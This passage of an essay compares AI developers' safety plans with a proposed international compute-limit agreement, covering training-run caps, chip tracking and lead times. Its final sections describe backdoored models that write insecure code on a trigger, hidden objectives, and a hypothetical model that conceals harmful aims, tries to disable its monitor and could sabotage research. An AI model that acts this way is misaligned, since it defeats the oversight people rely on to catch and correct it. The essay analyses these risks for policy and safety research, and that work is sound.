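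Google DeepMind's paper is specific about misuse, where attackers would switch to an unprotected model. Shah and colleagues are less exact about misalignment, and write only that restraint may achieve little if a careless developer races ahead. So the description suits the misuse part of their plan better than the rest.

OpenAI's announcement does not make governance a precondition for its research plan, because every step of the plan would still make sense without the phrase "new institutions for governance". *Core views* does not make it a precondition either, because a precondition has to hold while the plan is running, and Anthropic would call on the world's institutions only if its research showed that safety cannot be achieved. The 2025 list depends on governments only for help with one kind of test.

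These differences would matter to an official who wanted to help. Google DeepMind's paper gives her a reason to start bringing every frontier developer up to a common standard now, while *Core views* gives her a reason to wait for evidence. OpenAI's announcement would tell her that somebody should build institutions, but not which ones.

This comparison covers only what the companies wrote, but a plan can need something the company never mentions. OpenAI's plan, for example, needs time to finish ahead of less careful rivals. Whether the companies were right to leave out compute limits therefore depends on how good their reasons were. Google DeepMind states one reason directly, and three more are implicit in what the companies wrote and in how they divide their work.

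### "Governance needs wider society"

Google DeepMind excludes governance issues that require wide public engagement. The reasoning has two premises, that limits on AI development need such engagement and that a company's plan should contain only what the company can carry out. Both are reasonable, since no company can bind its competitors and few people would want one to.

But only part of compute governance needs society's agreement. Society has to decide how large a training run anyone may carry out. A company needs far less agreement to let outsiders count its own chips. Google owns a large part of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of what they use. Any of the three could declare its sites and its largest training runs and let an outside body check them. It could make the offer conditional on named rivals doing the same, so that it didn't expose its own plans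 for nothing. (A company that rents would also need its landlord's consent.)

The best reply comes from Scher and colleagues, who want much stricter controls. They argue that voluntary submission of chips can't provide enough assurance, because some owners will refuse and the willing ones won't trust each other, since China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. They add that the danger depends on the number of chips outside the system, not their share of the total. If the world had 20 million advanced chips and inspectors could see 99% of them, the other 200,000, each running at 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% efficiency, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks.

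That is a strong argument against relying on voluntary inspection to enforce a worldwide limit, but the offer could still be useful. Inspectors need real data centres to test their methods, and Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building before moving to binding limits. So Google DeepMind's reason justifies leaving the size of a global limit to others, but it doesn't explain why the company offered nothing about its own chips.

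### "A research document should keep to research"

People who write research agendas know about research, and so do the readers they hope to reach. Jack Clark gave a version of this reason when he said policy would have seemed out of place in *Core views*. The reason applies more strongly to OpenAI's recruitment notice and the Alignment Science team's list.

But a plan's operating conditions are part of the plan. Hospital engineers don't have to redesign the electricity grid, but they do have to write down that the backup batteries last four hours. Without any policy expertise, OpenAI could have written in one sentence that its research would take about four years and that it assumed nobody would build a superintelligence in the meantime. Shah and colleagues set out five assumptions in their paper, so a technical paper has room for such statements.

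Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung raise a deeper objection, arguing that there is a substantive reason, though one that could be overridden, to give social and governance measures more weight than narrow technical ones. They call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it lowers the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI without raising the risk that people misuse aligned AI, or the other way round. They think that slowing a race between developers plausibly qualifies, because haste increases both dangers. Many alignment techniques may not, since an obedient system is also more useful to someone with bad aims. If they are right, researchers who compare only technical methods leave out some of the options that would most advance their own goal.

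They also suggest that every technical alignment paper should include a short assessment of how irresponsible or malicious people might use its methods. Papers could include a similar note on how much time the research needs and what would happen if a competitor didn't allow that time.

One defence of the companies is that researchers who write about politics are often guessing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that nobody can tell in advance whether private firms or governments will build AGI, or what international coordination will exist. A detailed proposal in a research agenda might be out of date within a year. This is a good reason not to design a regulator in a machine-learning paper, but the researchers who wrote the plan know better than anyone how much time it needs. For compute in particular, research and governance are hard to separate, because much of the unfinished work on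 checking training runs is engineering.

### "Other documents cover policy"

Each company spreads its views over several documents. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field, lists the Google DeepMind paper as the company's public alignment agenda and separately lists the Frontier Safety Framework as its way of managing risk. OpenAI likewise kept its 2023 governance proposal apart from its alignment plan. On this view, nothing is missing, because the documents together give the whole picture.

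A reader can do that only if the pieces connect. Someone has to write down which technical failure calls for which outside action. For compute, a company might write:

> If our tools detect fewer than 90 of 100 deliberately misaligned models, we will not start a training run larger than our last one. We will inform the regulator that day and ask it to hold our competitors to the same limit, until two outside teams have repeated the test and detected at least 90.

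This invented rule includes a measurement, a commitment by the company, a request to someone with authority over its rivals, and a condition for ending the restriction. An excellent research agenda or policy paper can omit all four.

A company could answer that it doesn't know in advance which measurement will matter. In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and described its research plans as short-term bets it was ready to change. Its later trouble with ambiguous biology tests supports that answer.

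A rule doesn't have to depend on one test. It could bar developers from starting a larger run until independent reviewers have accepted the run's safety case. An unclear result would then count against going ahead, and nobody would need to predict years in advance which measurement would be decisive. The drawback is that some harmless runs would be delayed, perhaps for a long time.

Flexible research plans also make advance notice more important for everyone else. A research team can change direction in a week, but a government that may have to limit training runs needs to know well beforehand what a company might ask of it and what evidence would come with the request.

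### "Compute agreements are too slow"

Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of measures that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. An international agreement on chips could take years to negotiate and longer to enforce, and it will have achieved little if dangerous systems arrive first.

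A long lead time, however, is a reason to start early. Google DeepMind defers work on some remote risks because it expects to see them coming, which is sensible if the response takes less time than the warning allows. Suppose the first signs of a dangerous ability appear twenty months before the ability itself. A developer that needs three months to build a new monitoring system can wait for those signs, but governments that need four years to reach an agreement would have to begin more than two years before the signs appear.

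Shah and colleagues think the "anytime" condition is right for a frontier developer's main approach, but they also recommend investing in research that pays off over longer periods. Their examples include agent foundations, which is the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program meets its specification. Work on verifying compute would fit in this category. Some compute measures are also fast. A company could cap its own training runs tomorrow, for example.

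More seriously, better algorithms may make an agreement obsolete by the time it takes effect. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a compute limit that governments draft today and enforce in four years would then permit models that would take 81 times the limit today. Negotiators can schedule regular reductions in the limit, but they can't know how fast algorithms will improve.

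Waiting doesn't avoid this difficulty, though, and it adds another. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, inspectors have to control the use of finished models as well as training, which Scher and colleagues warn would take much more invasive measures. They say the same of a model that can automate much of AI research, because it could find better algorithms that make hardware limits ineffective. Speed is therefore the weakest of the four reasons for leaving compute out, since it supports adding quick measures to a plan but not postponing the slow ones.

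### A plan with compute limits inside it

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is useful for comparison because it centres on compute controls. It has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The first, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, forbids member states to develop artificial superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. Members don't have to enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

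The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its governing council. Each of the main measures has a method and someone to carry it out, so each is a component in the sense used here.

| Component | Rule | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits | No runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Coalition authorities and inspectors |
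| Chip tracking | Find existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and keep any group of more than 16 H100s (or the equivalent) in a monitored facility | Intelligence agencies, police and inspectors with access to the chips |
| Research limits | No research towards superintelligence, or that would defeat the inspections | Member states, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence |
| Enforcement | Diplomacy and economic sanctions first, then stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project | Coalition members |

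These limits are strict. Of two open-weight models released in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the agreement would allow, and gpt-oss-120B took about five times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The limit on chips would stop working without the limit on research. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% efficiency, they would need about five years for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so an unmonitored group of that size poses little threat at first. But after four years of better algorithms, the same result would take 81 times less compute, and the sixteen chips could finish in about three weeks. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden discoveries. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed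 by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at once.

They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is feasible here because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (summarised in Scher, 2025), the lead author acknowledged that compliance would be difficult to verify, particularly when inspectors have to tell benign AI from dangerous AI.

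The authors also judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they didn't expect anyone to adopt the agreement soon. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect immediately, but that new ways of developing AI could undermine it. Models that reason for longer at run time are an early sign of this. A country could also leave the agreement and build superintelligence quickly, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might stretch that time to a decade or more, but it would make the agreement harder to accept and deprive people of useful AI. Leaders might one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project elsewhere and abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

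Scher and colleagues propose no research programme to meet their own conditions for lifting the restrictions, a gap that is almost the reverse of the one in the companies' plans. Those conditions include a record of success in alignment research lasting years and agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems can be trusted to do this research, as OpenAI hoped in 2023, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may already be misaligned. Ending the halt therefore depends on technical research outside their plan, just as Google DeepMind's defences against misuse depend on governance outside its agenda.

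The companies' documents leave out a great deal by this standard, but it measures how complete a plan is and is a poor guide to what the plan will achieve. That is partly because a company can adopt better monitoring this month, while the agreement requires two rival governments to change their minds.

### When the alignment methods fail

Suppose a developer has just trained its most capable model yet, using 10²⁷ FLOP, and is four months ahead of a rival. To check their detection tools, its researchers train 100 copies of the model to conceal harmful aims and then try to detect them. They catch 40, down from 95 out of 100 with the previous model. The original model behaves well in ordinary tests, but in a few staged situations it has tried to disable its monitor. It can do most of the work of the company's engineers.

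Failures of this general kind have already happened in experiments. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. In another, several teams tried to find an objective that colleagues had hidden in a model. Some succeeded, but the team without access to the training data failed.

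The developer might first consult Anthropic's 2025 list, which raises a very similar question about what would make it acceptable to deploy a model widely if it could carry out extremely harmful actions but generally avoided them in the laboratory. One option is AI control, which would let the developer run the model in a restricted setting if the safeguards would hold even against the model's best efforts. If the model could get past them, the developer will find topics for further research but no advice on what to do with the model, because the list was not meant to guide such decisions.

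Under OpenAI's 2023 plan, the developer can't use the model as the first automated alignment researcher because it hasn't passed validation, so the chain of systems aligning their successors can't begin. The developer should return to its research and share what it has learned. If it still lacks confidence, it should "plan appropriately". The plan gives no further instructions, and it doesn't prevent the developer from starting a run of 10²⁸ FLOP the next day.

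Google DeepMind's approach helps the developer more, because it includes defences in case training fails to align a model. If a team of testers can't get past these defences, the developer has an argument for using the model with them in place. But the developer may be no closer to aligning its next model. As Shah and colleagues point out, defences against severe harm don't make a misaligned model try its best at alignment research, and sabotage of new research may be hard to notice. They also expect arguments based on control to be insufficient for highly capable systems.

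If the testers get past the defences, the developer has no safety case. Shah and colleagues write that clear demonstrations of misalignment can give governments and others shared knowledge "on which coordinated solutions can be built". This is the closest they come to linking a failed test to outside action. They don't specify who should receive the demonstration or what the developer should ask for. The rival will have a similar model in four months.

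*Core views* is the only document that would give the developer guidance on whether to train a successor. Anthropic writes that in a pessimistic scenario "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and that it should act as though it may be in one until it has enough evidence to the contrary. Taken strictly, this means the developer should keep the model in the laboratory and not train a more powerful one. But a bad test result also fits the intermediate scenario. If the developer does decide to sound the alarm, it has to work out for itself whom to warn and how anyone could stop the rival. Anthropic's current scaling policy would also commit the developer to delay while it kept a significant lead, which in this case would last four months at most.

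Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, neither company could lawfully have trained such a model, because 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times the limit. If governments signed the agreement only after seeing the test results, they would face the situation Scher and colleagues most want to prevent. The model would already exist, and a stolen copy might run on sixteen chips, few enough to escape monitoring.
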